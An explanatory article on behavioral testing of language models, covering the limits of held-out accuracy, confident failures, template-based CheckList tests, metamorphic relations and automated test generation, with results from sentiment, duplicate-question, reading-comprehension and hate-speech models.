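# Behavioral testing of language models with templates and with human-AI test generation

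## Why a model with high test accuracy can still fail predictably

In behavioral testing, a tester gives a language model inputs whose correct handling the tester already knows, and counts how often the model gets them wrong. Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language models with CheckList, in which people write sentence patterns that a program expands into many test cases. In AdaTest (2022), a second language model proposes the test cases and a person chooses among them. Both methods supplement accuracy on held-out examples, a much more common measure, by testing for what it leaves out.

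### What held-out accuracy measures

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for instance, labels a customer's message positive, negative or neutral. To build one, developers collect thousands of texts with the right label attached, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels mostly match those in the collection. Because a classifier could achieve this by memorising the collection, developers set part of it aside before training and use that part for testing. Held-out accuracy is the share of these set-aside examples that the trained classifier labels correctly.

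Developers who try many models on the same held-out set and keep the one with the highest accuracy will underestimate that model's true error, sometimes by a lot. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore recommends locking the set away until the end of the analysis. Following that advice, or testing on fresh data, fixes the problem.

Even disciplined testing has another limit, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. A kind of sentence that is rare in the training set is also rare in the test set, and if the dataset's creators accidentally left a clue to the right label, it appears in both. Held-out accuracy is therefore a decent estimate of how the model will do on new examples from the same source, but a poor guide to how it will do on anything else.

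Accidental clues are common. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) examined datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and concluded that such clues inflate scores because a model can solve large portions of the test set from the clues alone. It also cited earlier work on choosing the right ending for a short story, in which models trained only on the endings had reached state-of-the-art results.

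Verma (2026) audited a collection of about 45,000 news articles that researchers often use to train fake-news detectors, in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* The real articles all come from a single news agency, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a classifier can score very well on this collection by checking for that one word.

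Removing the agency's name barely helps. Verma measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model catches most of the fake articles and most of the articles it marks as fake are fake. Removing the name and the duplicate articles lowered the F1 of a simple word-counting model from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Also deleting the 1,000 most predictive words lowered it only to 0.926, because the two groups of articles differ in house style throughout, with attribution phrases and weekday datelines in one group and image credits in the other.

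Verma then trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on articles about some subjects and tested it on articles about others. Its F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects but 0.26 on the new subjects, where it marked almost everything as fake. Part of the drop occurs because F1 depends on the proportion of fake articles, which was only 12% for the new subjects, against 46% in an ordinary random split. With the proportions matched, F1 is 0.69, which is still a very large drop that could not be seen in the held-out score. Unusually, the corpus's two labels coincide with two sets of publishers, and the new subjects also had new publishing styles, so the size of the drop probably does not generalize to better-built datasets.

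### How an average hides a pattern

Sometimes the held-out data does contain the cases a model gets wrong, and the trouble is that a single number averages over them. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on each kind of input, weighted by how common that kind is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k (\text{share of kind } k) \times (\text{accuracy on kind } k)$$

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concludes that a reported accuracy depends directly on the mix of easy and hard items in the test set. In one of its examples, a question-answering model was tested on a popular dataset whose test questions partly overlap with the training questions. The model scored 76% on questions it had seen in training and below 2% on those where neither the question nor its answer had appeared in training.

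A model can have high overall accuracy and still get most sentences with a particular pattern wrong. Suppose a sentiment classifier is tested on 10,000 held-out sentences, and 100 of them contain such a pattern, such as a negation at the end ("I expected to hate the hotel, but I didn't"). The model gets 80 of those 100 wrong but classifies 95% of the other sentences correctly.

| Sentences (invented numbers) | Number | Right | Accuracy |
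|---|---|---|---|
| With the pattern | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All others | 9,900 | 9,405 | 95% |
| Whole held-out set | 10,000 | 9,425 | 94.25% |

The model's accuracy would have been 95.05% if it had handled all 100 pattern sentences correctly, so the defect lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points. On a smaller held-out set of 1,000 sentences, nobody could detect the defect from overall accuracy, because chance differences in which sentences are included typically shift the accuracy by about 0.7 points either way. But for a user who writes this way half the time, the model is right on only 57.5% of sentences, and the errors keep occurring on the same pattern.

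That last property makes the failure predictable. The model also makes 495 errors on the other sentences, and perhaps no rule connects them. But anyone who knows about the late negation can predict which sentences the model will probably get wrong, write more of them, and tell the developers what to repair.

One remedy is to split the held-out set into groups and report accuracy for each, but this helps only for groups that somebody thought of and that have enough examples in the data. The groups can also be too coarse. Ribeiro and colleagues looked at two classifiers trained on movie reviews. On the held-out sentences that contained some form of negation, 18% of the set, the models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate. Both failed tests made of simple negated sentences. Movie reviews that contain a "not" usually offer plenty of other evidence about the reviewer's opinion, which may be why accuracy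 on the group was high.

Current models are far stronger, but average accuracy still overstates their reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but those five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Some of that drop would occur even if errors were independent, since four answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only about 89% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence of scattered unreliability than of blind spots like the one in the invented example. The errors were concentrated in one area, however, with 73% of the wrong answers across the models involving visual perception.

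### Confident failures

A developer might accept that some blind spots will remain and plan around them. Most classifiers produce a probability for each label, and the highest probability serves as the model's confidence. A system can then use a deferral rule that sends out answers with confidence above some threshold, say 0.95, and passes the other cases to a person. If errors came mostly with low confidence, this rule would catch most of them.

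A confident failure is a wrong output that the model gives high probability, so the deferral rule lets it through. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls these errors unknown unknowns and calls low-confidence errors known unknowns. Its example is an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn colour and ignore whiskers and noses. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

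The same learned rule produces both the wrong answer and the high confidence, because by that rule a white animal is a clear case. Low confidence tends to mark inputs where the learned cues are weak or conflict, not inputs where a strong cue points the wrong way, and training never penalised the model for relying on this one. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that methods built to find low-confidence errors, such as active learning, in which people label the examples the model is least sure of, therefore cannot find these errors. They also argue that such errors cluster when biased training data causes them. Here every white dog is at risk, and a search can use that pattern to find the errors.

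The number of wrong answers that pass a confidence threshold varies greatly with the model. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs of fairly small open models on some 22,000 factual questions. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. Confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in an answer. If a system gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 and sent the other questions to a person, about 3% of the answers it gave using the base version of Qwen3-8B would be wrong (50 wrong and 1,885 right). With the instruction-trained version, 26% would be wrong (1,768 wrong and 5,140 right), even though the system would send more than two thirds of the questions to a person.

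The exact counts are uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper found 924 confident errors for the instruction-trained Qwen3-8B rather than 1,768, but the direction of the difference was the same in all five pairs. Asking again would not have helped much. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the instruction-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases.

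Making a model more cautious reduces confident failures, but it also reduces the number of right answers. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small and by now old model, on 532 yes-or-no factual items and asked it to state its confidence. When the model had to answer every item, it got 21.1% of them wrong while stating a confidence of 0.8 or more. When it was allowed to abstain, that share fell to 2.8%, but it answered only 42.7% of the items, and the share of all items it got right fell from 63.9% to 31.8%. This is one model on one home-made set of questions, so the size of the trade-off will differ elsewhere. A developer who cannot give up half the right answers needs to search for the confident failures instead.

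### Black-box testing and the oracle problem

In black-box testing, a software engineering method, the tester checks what a system can do by comparing inputs with outputs, without using any knowledge of its internal structure. To test a program that squares numbers, for example, the tester enters 3 and expects 9. Ribeiro and colleagues take the method from a 1995 book by Boris Beizer and also call it behavioral testing. It suits language models well because their internals consist of millions or billions of numbers that no one can read as rules, companies often sell access to a model without revealing how they trained it, and the same tests work on any model that does the same task.

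The tester also chooses the inputs, so a rare pattern can fill an entire test. In the invented example above, a test made only of late negations would show a failure rate of around 80%, while the model's error rate on the held-out set is 5.75%. Both figures are correct, but the failure rate measures how the model handles one pattern, not how often users will write it.

A test needs both an input and a way to decide whether the output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior, and trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In a later passage quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden says an oracle can take almost any form, including a table of answers, a hand calculation or an informal description of what the program is for. Barr and colleagues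 observe that researchers had worked for nearly four decades, with great success, on generating test inputs automatically, but that none of those advances addressed how to check the outputs.

For the squaring program, the oracle is a line of arithmetic, but there is rarely an equivalent for language. A program can instantly fill the blank in "The soup was not ___" with a thousand adjectives, but the correct labels still have to be decided. "Not bad" is mild praise, while "not spicy" may be a complaint or a relief, depending on who ordered the soup. A classifier's answers can't be marked right or wrong until somebody labels each sentence and discards those with no definite label.

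Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behavior, so an unsound one misses some failures. They call it complete if it accepts all correct behavior, so an incomplete one raises false alarms. False alarms are especially harmful when the aim is to collect failures. Suppose a program generates 1,000 test cases and the expected answer is wrong in 50 of them. A model that handles every sentence correctly will show a 5% failure rate, and a search for failures will return only those 50 faulty test cases.

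A tester can sometimes state how two outputs should relate without knowing what either should be. Swapping one city for another in a message to an airline should usually not change its sentiment, so a changed prediction indicates a failure even if no one has labelled the message. Someone still has to judge whether the relation holds, and it does not hold for every pair of cities. Barr and colleagues conclude that when neither a specification nor such a relation is enough, the last source of the answer is a person who knows the informal, unwritten expectations and norms.

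True labels are expensive, so Lakkaraju and colleagues limit their use in searching for errors that a model makes with high confidence. Their search may request only a fixed number of labels from an oracle. It earns a point for each error it finds and can lose part of a point for each label it requests. CheckList, AdaTest and their successors have made test inputs very easy to produce, but they can be judged in a similar way, by how well they find the failures that held-out accuracy misses and how much human judgment they need to do it.

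## How tests are written from templates

CheckList helps testers decide what to test by giving them a grid to fill in cell by cell, with capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns. It also provides software that expands one template into many test cases, which helps testers write enough cases to measure what they are testing.

### Choosing what to test

Software engineers often test a program one component at a time. Language models rarely have such components, so Ribeiro and colleagues ask testers to identify the capabilities a task needs and test the whole model on each one. They suggest ten capabilities to start from. The examples below are based on their tests of sentiment classifiers and of models that decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.

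| Capability | Example of what the model should get right |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | "This was a good flight." is positive |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms) | Becoming "more vocal" and becoming "more outspoken" are the same thing |
| Robustness | A typo does not change a message's sentiment |
| Named entities | Neither does a different destination |
| Fairness | "I am a black woman." is neutral |
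| Temporal order | Eating before 10pm differs from eating after 10pm |
| Negation | "The food is not poor." is not negative |
| Coreference | With Jack and Lindsey, "his family" means Jack's |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" differs from "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" |
| Logic | If question A duplicates B, then B duplicates A |

Testers should add other capabilities, and they can leave cells empty where a type of test makes no sense. The right expectation also depends on the task. Changing a person's name in a complaint to an airline should not change the sentiment, but changing the name in only one of two matching questions should mean they no longer match.

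### The three types of test

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the target model gives to input $x$, and $p(x)$ for the probability it gives to positive sentiment.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known labels, much like the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of code. The model passes a test case if

$$f(x) \in Y$$

where $Y$ is the set of acceptable labels. $Y$ often has one member, but "The food is not poor." could reasonably be positive or neutral. The sentences are short on purpose, so that the model has few other clues to the right label.

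An invariance test applies a change $t$ that should not matter, such as a typo or a new city name, and expects

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure only if the label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. Two of their sentiment classifiers were trained only on the labels positive and negative, so the researchers treated any probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. Without the 0.1 threshold, a small change from 0.64 to 0.68 would count as a failure because the label would change from neutral to positive.

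A directional expectation test applies a change that should move the output one way, if it moves it at all. After adding a negative phrase $c$, such as "You are lame.", to the end of a tweet, the tester expects

$$p(x + c) \le p(x) + 0.1$$

This test requires only that an insult not make the message noticeably more positive, so a model that ignored the insult would pass. Other directional tests specify the label that the change should produce. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues took two duplicate questions about the population of England and replaced "England" with "Turkey" in one, which made "not duplicates" the correct label.

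### Why two of the three need no labels

Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, a method that Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed for ordinary software in *Metamorphic Testing*. The method constructs new tests from those the program has passed, which testers usually set aside because they revealed no error. In one example, a faulty search program correctly finds the number 25 in a sorted list, but searching for its two neighbours, 18 and 40, exposes the fault.

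The method is most useful when a single answer is hard to check. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route between two points in a large network has length 34. If every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest route back must also have length 34. If the program gives a different length for the return trip, the tester knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, even without knowing the true length.

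Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, call the original input the source test case and the altered one the follow-up. The relation between the outputs need not be equality. Adding a keyword to a web search should not increase the number of results, so with $q$ for the query and $k$ for the extra keyword,

$$\text{Count}(q) \ge \text{Count}(q + k)$$

In one example, a search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and a search for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. The search engine passed because the narrower search returned fewer results. A directional expectation test works the same way but compares probabilities instead of result counts.

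Each of these relations compares outputs of the system under test with each other rather than with a correct answer, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run invariance and directional tests on unlabelled tweets to airlines. When a directional test does name a label, that label follows from the change made to the input. The tester still has to judge how a change should affect the output, but can make that judgment once and apply it to thousands of messages.

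These relations check only consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. A sentiment classifier that called every message neutral with probability 0.5 would pass every invariance test, and every directional test that requires the prediction to become no more positive. A test suite therefore also needs some labelled cases.

### Expanding one template

Ribeiro and colleagues generalised the sentence "I didn't love the food." into the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose a tester fills its three slots from these lists:

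- {NEGATION}: didn't, can't say I
- {POS_VERB}: love, like, enjoy
- {THING}: food, flight, service, seat

The program forms the Cartesian product, meaning every combination of one entry from each list, which gives $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ sentences. The tester expects "negative" for all of them. With invented outputs, the wrong answers might fall like this, each cell covering the four things:

| Wrong answers (invented) | love | like | enjoy | Failure rate |
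|---|---|---|---|---|
| didn't | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3/12 = 25% |
| can't say I | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 9/12 = 75% |
| Both | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 12/24 = 50% |

A tester who had only thought of "didn't" would have reported a 25% failure rate and missed the worse problem. The overall failure rate also depends on which words are in the lists. Adding a third negation that the model handles perfectly would add 12 right answers and lower the rate to 33%, although the model would be no better.

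If the tester adds "miss" to the positive verbs, because "I miss the food" expresses fondness, the number of generated sentences grows to 32. Some of the new sentences fit the negative label, such as "I can't say I miss the food", which is clearly negative. But "I didn't miss the flight" normally means that the passenger caught the plane. A classifier that calls this sentence neutral is right, but the test counts its answer as a failure. Labelling a whole template at once saves a lot of work, but a sentence can get its label without anyone reading it.

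To save the tester effort, CheckList can suggest entries for the lists with a masked language model, which has learned to guess a hidden word from the words around it. The tester writes "I really {mask} the flight." and RoBERTa suggests words such as "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The model predicts only which words fit the gap, so the tester has to sort them into positive, negative and neutral lists. The tester should also check that the words are grammatical in the template that will use them. The earlier template about food, for example, needs "love", because "I didn't loved the food" is ungrammatical.

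Suggestions for some gaps don't need sorting. In "This is a good {mask}", the adjective already makes the sentence positive, so almost any noun will do. For invariance tests, CheckList can keep only suggestions that are synonyms of the original word in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. It also includes lists of names, cities, nationalities and religions, and ready-made changes such as typos and contractions. A new change is harder to program than a template, but it can be applied to any number of existing messages, so it tests the model on language that people really wrote.

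### Templates for reasoning

Deciding whether one sentence follows from another can require arithmetic, knowledge of geography or a sense of what a speaker meant to imply. Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021), in *LoNLI*, found CheckList's list of capabilities unsuitable for this task, partly because it mixes broad categories with narrow ones. They instead drew up 17 categories from linguistics and logic, including quantifiers ("some", "all"), spatial reasoning, counting and presupposition. They then wrote 363 templates in close to 40 hours and generated 1,000 examples from each.

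In these templates, the label depends on how the slots relate to each other. The earlier *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) includes one that begins "{NAME1} and {NAME2} are from {CTRY1} and {CTRY2} respectively." This sentence entails "{NAME1} is from {CTRY1}" and contradicts "{NAME1} is from {CTRY2}". Both statements share the same number of words with the first sentence, so a model that relies only on word overlap cannot label both correctly.

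A plain Cartesian product of this template's values would include "Helen and Barbara are from Brazil and Brazil respectively", for which the second label is wrong, so the program needs a rule that the two countries differ. In another template, someone asks for more money than a second person has, so the second amount must be smaller than the first.

Other templates have no clearly right label, whatever fills the slots. In one example from Tarunesh and colleagues, toothpaste and eyeliner are on a table, and Jane asks for the eyeliner. They expected the label "follows" for the conclusion that she did not ask for the toothpaste. Their two annotators checked five examples from every template and agreed well overall, but they split evenly on this one between "follows" and "neither follows nor contradicts". All 1,000 examples from the template have the same doubtful label.

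### One sentence, a thousand times

A thousand examples from one template are less varied than their number suggests, because they share one sentence structure and differ only in the words filled in. Tarunesh and colleagues examined the template "{NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {PROFESSION}", from which the model should conclude that {NAME2} does not have that profession. They tried 16 professions, with 100 sentences for each profession and gender. With male names, the accuracy of BERT, an older pretrained model, ranged from 0% for "engineer" to 92% for "professor". A tester who used only "engineer", "poet" and "entrepreneur" would have reported a failure rate above 99%, while one who used only "doctor" and "professor" would have reported 14%.

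This also makes a measured failure rate less precise than the number of sentences implies. With female names, BERT's accuracy averaged over the 16 professions was about 34%. If the 1,600 sentences were independent, the standard error of that average would be 1.2 percentage points. But BERT tends to get sentences about the same profession right or wrong together. If we treat the professions as a random sample of those a tester might have listed, the standard error is about 7 points, the same as for roughly 45 independent sentences. Adding names would therefore tell the tester almost nothing, and adding professions or, better, templates would tell them more.

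When Tarunesh and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 2% of their template-generated examples, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. When they left one whole category out of training, its accuracy on that category averaged only 65%, so most of what it learned evidently did not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. The researchers had tried to vary the structure of the examples by reordering sentences and changing the number of people or objects involved, which is part of the reason they needed 363 templates.

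### Languages whose words must agree

Templates are easy to write in English because its words change form so little. CheckList can choose between "a lawyer" and "an engineer", but it has no general way to make one slot agree with another. In French, for example, Julien is "grand" and Juliette is "grande". Combining each name with each adjective form gives four sentences, two of them ungrammatical, and a model's errors on those two would be weak evidence about the capability being tested.

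*Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023) addresses this with M2C, a version of CheckList that handles word forms. In its French template "{first_name} est {adj.<first_name.GENDER>}", the program fills the second slot with the form of the adjective that matches the gender of the name. The same notation covers number, case and other grammatical features, and testers can add their own. Italian templates need a feature for the first sounds of a noun, since "the" is "il" before "treno", "l'" before "hotel" and "lo" before "studente".

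Even a grammatically correct translation of English tests would miss language features that English lacks. Swahili speakers, for example, count the hours from sunrise, so they call 11:30 in the morning 5:30. Hlavnova and Ruder wrote tests in 12 languages for features like this and for negation, numbers, space, time and comparison. On the features that the languages share, Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 averaged 98.1% in English and 83.9% in Swahili. It scored 69% on Swahili clock times.

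A single template can greatly change a model's average score. On a type of test about conditional comparisons ("if the flat were a bit smaller, she would buy it"), PaLM 2 scored 90.6% in English and 0% in Finnish. Its other nine Finnish scores average 98.5%, but including this one lowers the average to 88.7%. A score of exactly zero on 2,000 examples probably has one cause, which might be a consistent confusion in the model or a fault in the template or its list of accepted answers. The tester has to read some of the outputs to find out which.

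Deciding which answers to accept is difficult when the model writes text instead of choosing a label. Hlavnova and Ruder wrote patterns that match the various correct forms of each answer. This works for short answers like "next to the table", but not for long replies. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026), which names CheckList as a forerunner, recommends combining such automatic checks with reference answers, grading by another model, human review and repeated runs when the stakes are high.

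M2C still requires manual work. A program can produce the word forms for 55 languages, but its accuracy ranges from over 90% in many of them to 23% in Arabic, so Hlavnova and Ruder listed the forms by hand for their experiments. A native speaker who understands the grammar also has to write the templates.

### Automating the changes and the templates

A program can save labour by deriving new sentences from existing ones. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications*, do this with NLPLego. The tool strips a sentence to its grammatical core, then puts the removable parts back one at a time. From a sentence about a fire in Jacksonville, for example, it first makes "Downtown Jacksonville was ravaged by a fire", then adds the date, and finally adds that the fire had begun in a kitchen.

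The tool can also vary the removable parts by replacing words, using synonyms or a masked language model. Each pair of shorter and longer sentences can serve as a metamorphic test. For duplicate questions, Ji and colleagues assume that added detail makes a different question, so "How can I delete my Instagram account?" should not count as a duplicate of the same question from someone who has forgotten the password. This usually holds, but in one case the added detail only spelled out an abbreviation, so the reported failure was a false alarm.

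In sentiment tests, adding a positive part should not make the model rate a sentence as more negative, and adding a negative part should not make it rate the sentence as more positive. The target model itself labels the added part, which avoids human labelling. But if the model misjudges both the part and the full sentence in the same direction, the test reports no failure.

Reviewers judged that 94% to 97% of the generated sentences were correct in grammar and meaning, and that over 96% of the reported sentiment failures were real. The share of real failures was lower for CheckList, at about 66%, mostly because adding "not" to a factual statement does not necessarily change its sentiment. The comparison used only CheckList's automatic changes and left out the templates that people write and check.

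*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) automates the writing of templates. A large language model such as GPT-4 writes a description of a sentence type, a template, its word lists and the expected label. It also rates each template's fluency out of ten, with instructions to return only those that score at least 9.5. CheckList's software fills the slots, and RoBERTa swaps in further words. One template in the paper, about not liking a flight, has six slots with lists of 3, 2, 2, 8, 3 and 3 entries, which produce 864 sentences. They include "I can't say, given that I am from Brazil, that we welcome that seat", which is grammatical but not something a passenger would write.

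Five existing classifiers then vote on each test case, in place of a human check of the labels. The program discards a case as too easy if all five agree with the expected label, keeps it if three or four agree, and has another language model rewrite it if two or fewer agree. Later steps change the remaining cases further, including through deliberate attacks on the classifiers, and a final vote again removes every case that all five get right.

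Xing and colleagues report average failure rates of 31% on sentiment and 35% on sentence similarity, about twice as high as with CheckList's tests. But discarding the easy cases raises the failure rate whether or not the remaining tests are any better, and four of the eight target models were also among the voters. Suppose one of those four gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and all five voters are right on 700. Its errors must all be among the other 300, so removing the 700 raises its failure rate from 10% to 33% without finding any new failures.

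The expansion also lowers the quality of the text. In the fully automatic version for sentiment, a text-quality classifier rated 0.7% of the original test cases as low quality and 32% of the final ones. Some of this decline is intended, since the program adds typos and attacks, but some changes alter the meaning, such as when "delicious" food becomes "acceptable".

The vote is a weak check on the expected label. When most of the voting models predict a different label, the expected label may be wrong, or the models may be making the same mistake. The program rewrites the test case either way, so it can lose tests that reveal failures common to many models.

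## What template tests found in models that score well

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on sentiment analysis, duplicate question detection and reading comprehension, three tasks at which the models of 2020 seemed about as accurate as people. Those models are long out of date, but the test results made the case for template testing, and the objections to those results also apply to later studies.

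### Sentiment analysis

In November 2019 the researchers tested three paid services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and got similar results when they repeated the tests the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. On held-out data, BERT was 92.7% accurate and RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate.

| Failure rate (%) | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
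|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion: "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise, neutral words in the middle: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
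| Negated neutral statement: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

On held-out review sentences that contain a negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%. But when neutral words separated the negation from the praise, BERT failed 74.0% of the test cases and RoBERTa 30.2%. These results are compatible if reviewers rarely write such sentences. If BERT failed them just as often in real reviews, at most 11.5% of the held-out sentences with a negation could have this form (its 8.5% error rate divided by 74%), which is about 2% of the whole held-out set.

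The tests also revealed large differences between models with similar held-out accuracy. BERT and RoBERTa were 2.1 points apart on the whole held-out set and 2.4 points apart on its sentences with a negation. They were 78 points apart on template sentences with the negation at the end.

The paid services did worse than the two research models on almost every test that did not depend on the neutral label. This surprised the researchers, because the companies list social media as a use for these services and keep improving them with customer feedback. The services also reacted to details irrelevant to sentiment. Swapping one place name for another changed Google's prediction for 20.8% of tweets, and adding a random web link or Twitter handle changed Amazon's for 24.8%. Appending an insult such as "You are lame." made Google's score noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time.

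All three services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman." as neutral. BERT always labelled them as negative if the speaker was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and as positive if the speaker was Asian or straight.

### Duplicate questions and reading comprehension

On pairs of questions from Quora, BERT and RoBERTa had held-out accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%, both above human accuracy on that benchmark. Again, models with similar scores behaved very differently. One test paired a question about a person's life before becoming an agent with a question about their life afterwards. BERT labelled every such pair as duplicates, while RoBERTa labelled none of the pairs that way.

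RoBERTa had more trouble with who does what to whom. It should have labeled "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as duplicates, but it failed 98.6% of such pairs. It should have labeled "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as different, but it failed all of those. It also failed every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which are different too. Treating questions as duplicates whenever the names come in the same order would explain the first two results but not the third, where that shortcut gives the right answer. The failure rates don't show the cause, so a tester would have to try more patterns and recheck the expected labels to find it.

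For reading comprehension, the researchers tested a larger BERT model trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. Its F1 score, which here measures how closely the words of its answers match the reference answers, was 93.2 out of 100. Given a passage saying that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, the model answered "Mark" when asked who is not an actor. It failed every test case of this type. It also failed 82.4% of the cases that asked for one property of an object. For example, it answered "purple" when asked the size of a tiny purple box.

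One pair of templates revealed a gender stereotype. When the passage said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model named the man as the doctor in 89.1% of cases. When the sexes were reversed, it wrongly named the woman in only 3.2%. For "secretary" the imbalance was reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. This comparison is more convincing than a single failure rate because only the names and the job change, so an awkward template would raise the error rate equally in both directions.

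### How much these failures prove

Ribeiro and colleagues selected the published tests for their high failure rates, so averaging the results is a poor way to judge a model, and readers can't tell how many other tests the models passed. But the selection doesn't undermine the individual results much, because a model that handles a pattern well is very unlikely to fail 74% of a large test by chance.

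Template sentences can also be unnatural, and these were about airlines, whereas BERT and RoBERTa had learned sentiment from film reviews. The change of subject can't be the main cause of the failures, since BERT got every plain opinion about airlines right. Odd phrasing doesn't explain the failures on late negation either, because people do write sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." It is a stronger objection to the test with neutral words in the middle, since few passengers would write "given it's a Tuesday" partway through a complaint about a pilot. That test shows that BERT misses a negation when other words separate it from the praise, but the failure rate could be quite different with more natural interruptions.

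Some of the highest failure rates occurred because BERT and RoBERTa had no neutral label to learn from. BERT failed 94.6% of simple neutral statements such as "The company is Australian.", and RoBERTa failed 81.8%. The test counted middling probabilities as neutral, but this rarely helped them pass. The missing label also accounts for most of their failures on negated neutral statements such as "This aircraft is not private." and complicates any measure of their confidence. It doesn't explain the results on negated praise, where the expected label was negative. Amazon's service can return "neutral", so its 74.2% failure rate on negated neutral statements is a real weakness.

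Ribeiro and colleagues present CheckList as a complement to benchmarks, not a replacement. Many earlier collections of hard examples concentrated on extreme cases, whereas minimum functionality tests check cases that should be easy for any model with the capability. This reasonably answers the complaint that the sentences are unrepresentative, because a model that can't handle a short negated sentence has a gap, however rarely users write one. But because the tests are so easy, passing them is weak evidence that a model works well. The researchers concluded only that the paid services were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests, and people using AdaTest later found failures in areas where template tests had found none.

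### Hate speech, with the tests fixed in advance

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to models that detect hate speech, in a way that answers several of these objections. They chose what to test based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. They published the results of all 29 tests. The tests still lean towards likely failures, since they draw on known weaknesses, but nobody dropped a test because the models passed it.

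Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, and the other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless case differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. They produced 3,901 test cases, most of them from 460 templates, and had five trained annotators judge each one. If fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728. The annotators could also mark cases as unrealistic, but only 23 cases got such a mark, each from a single annotator, so template sentences can sound realistic.

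The researchers tested two BERT models, each trained on a different set of tweets, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The BERT models were close to the best of their time but had held-out F1 scores of only about 70 out of 100 (averaged over the two labels), so these failures were easier to anticipate from the scores than those in sentiment analysis. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* later ran the tests on three language models not trained specifically for the task and averaged their errors over several definitions of hate speech.

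| Harmless text marked as hateful (%) | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate: "No Muslim deserves to die" | 87 | 96 | 4 | 37 | under 24 | 22 |
| Criticism of hate that quotes it | 73 | 84 | 20 | 94 | 77 | 85 |
| Criticism of hate that refers to it | 71 | 82 | 21 | 80 | 42 | 69 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 79 | 16 | 0 | 8 | under 24 | under 20 |

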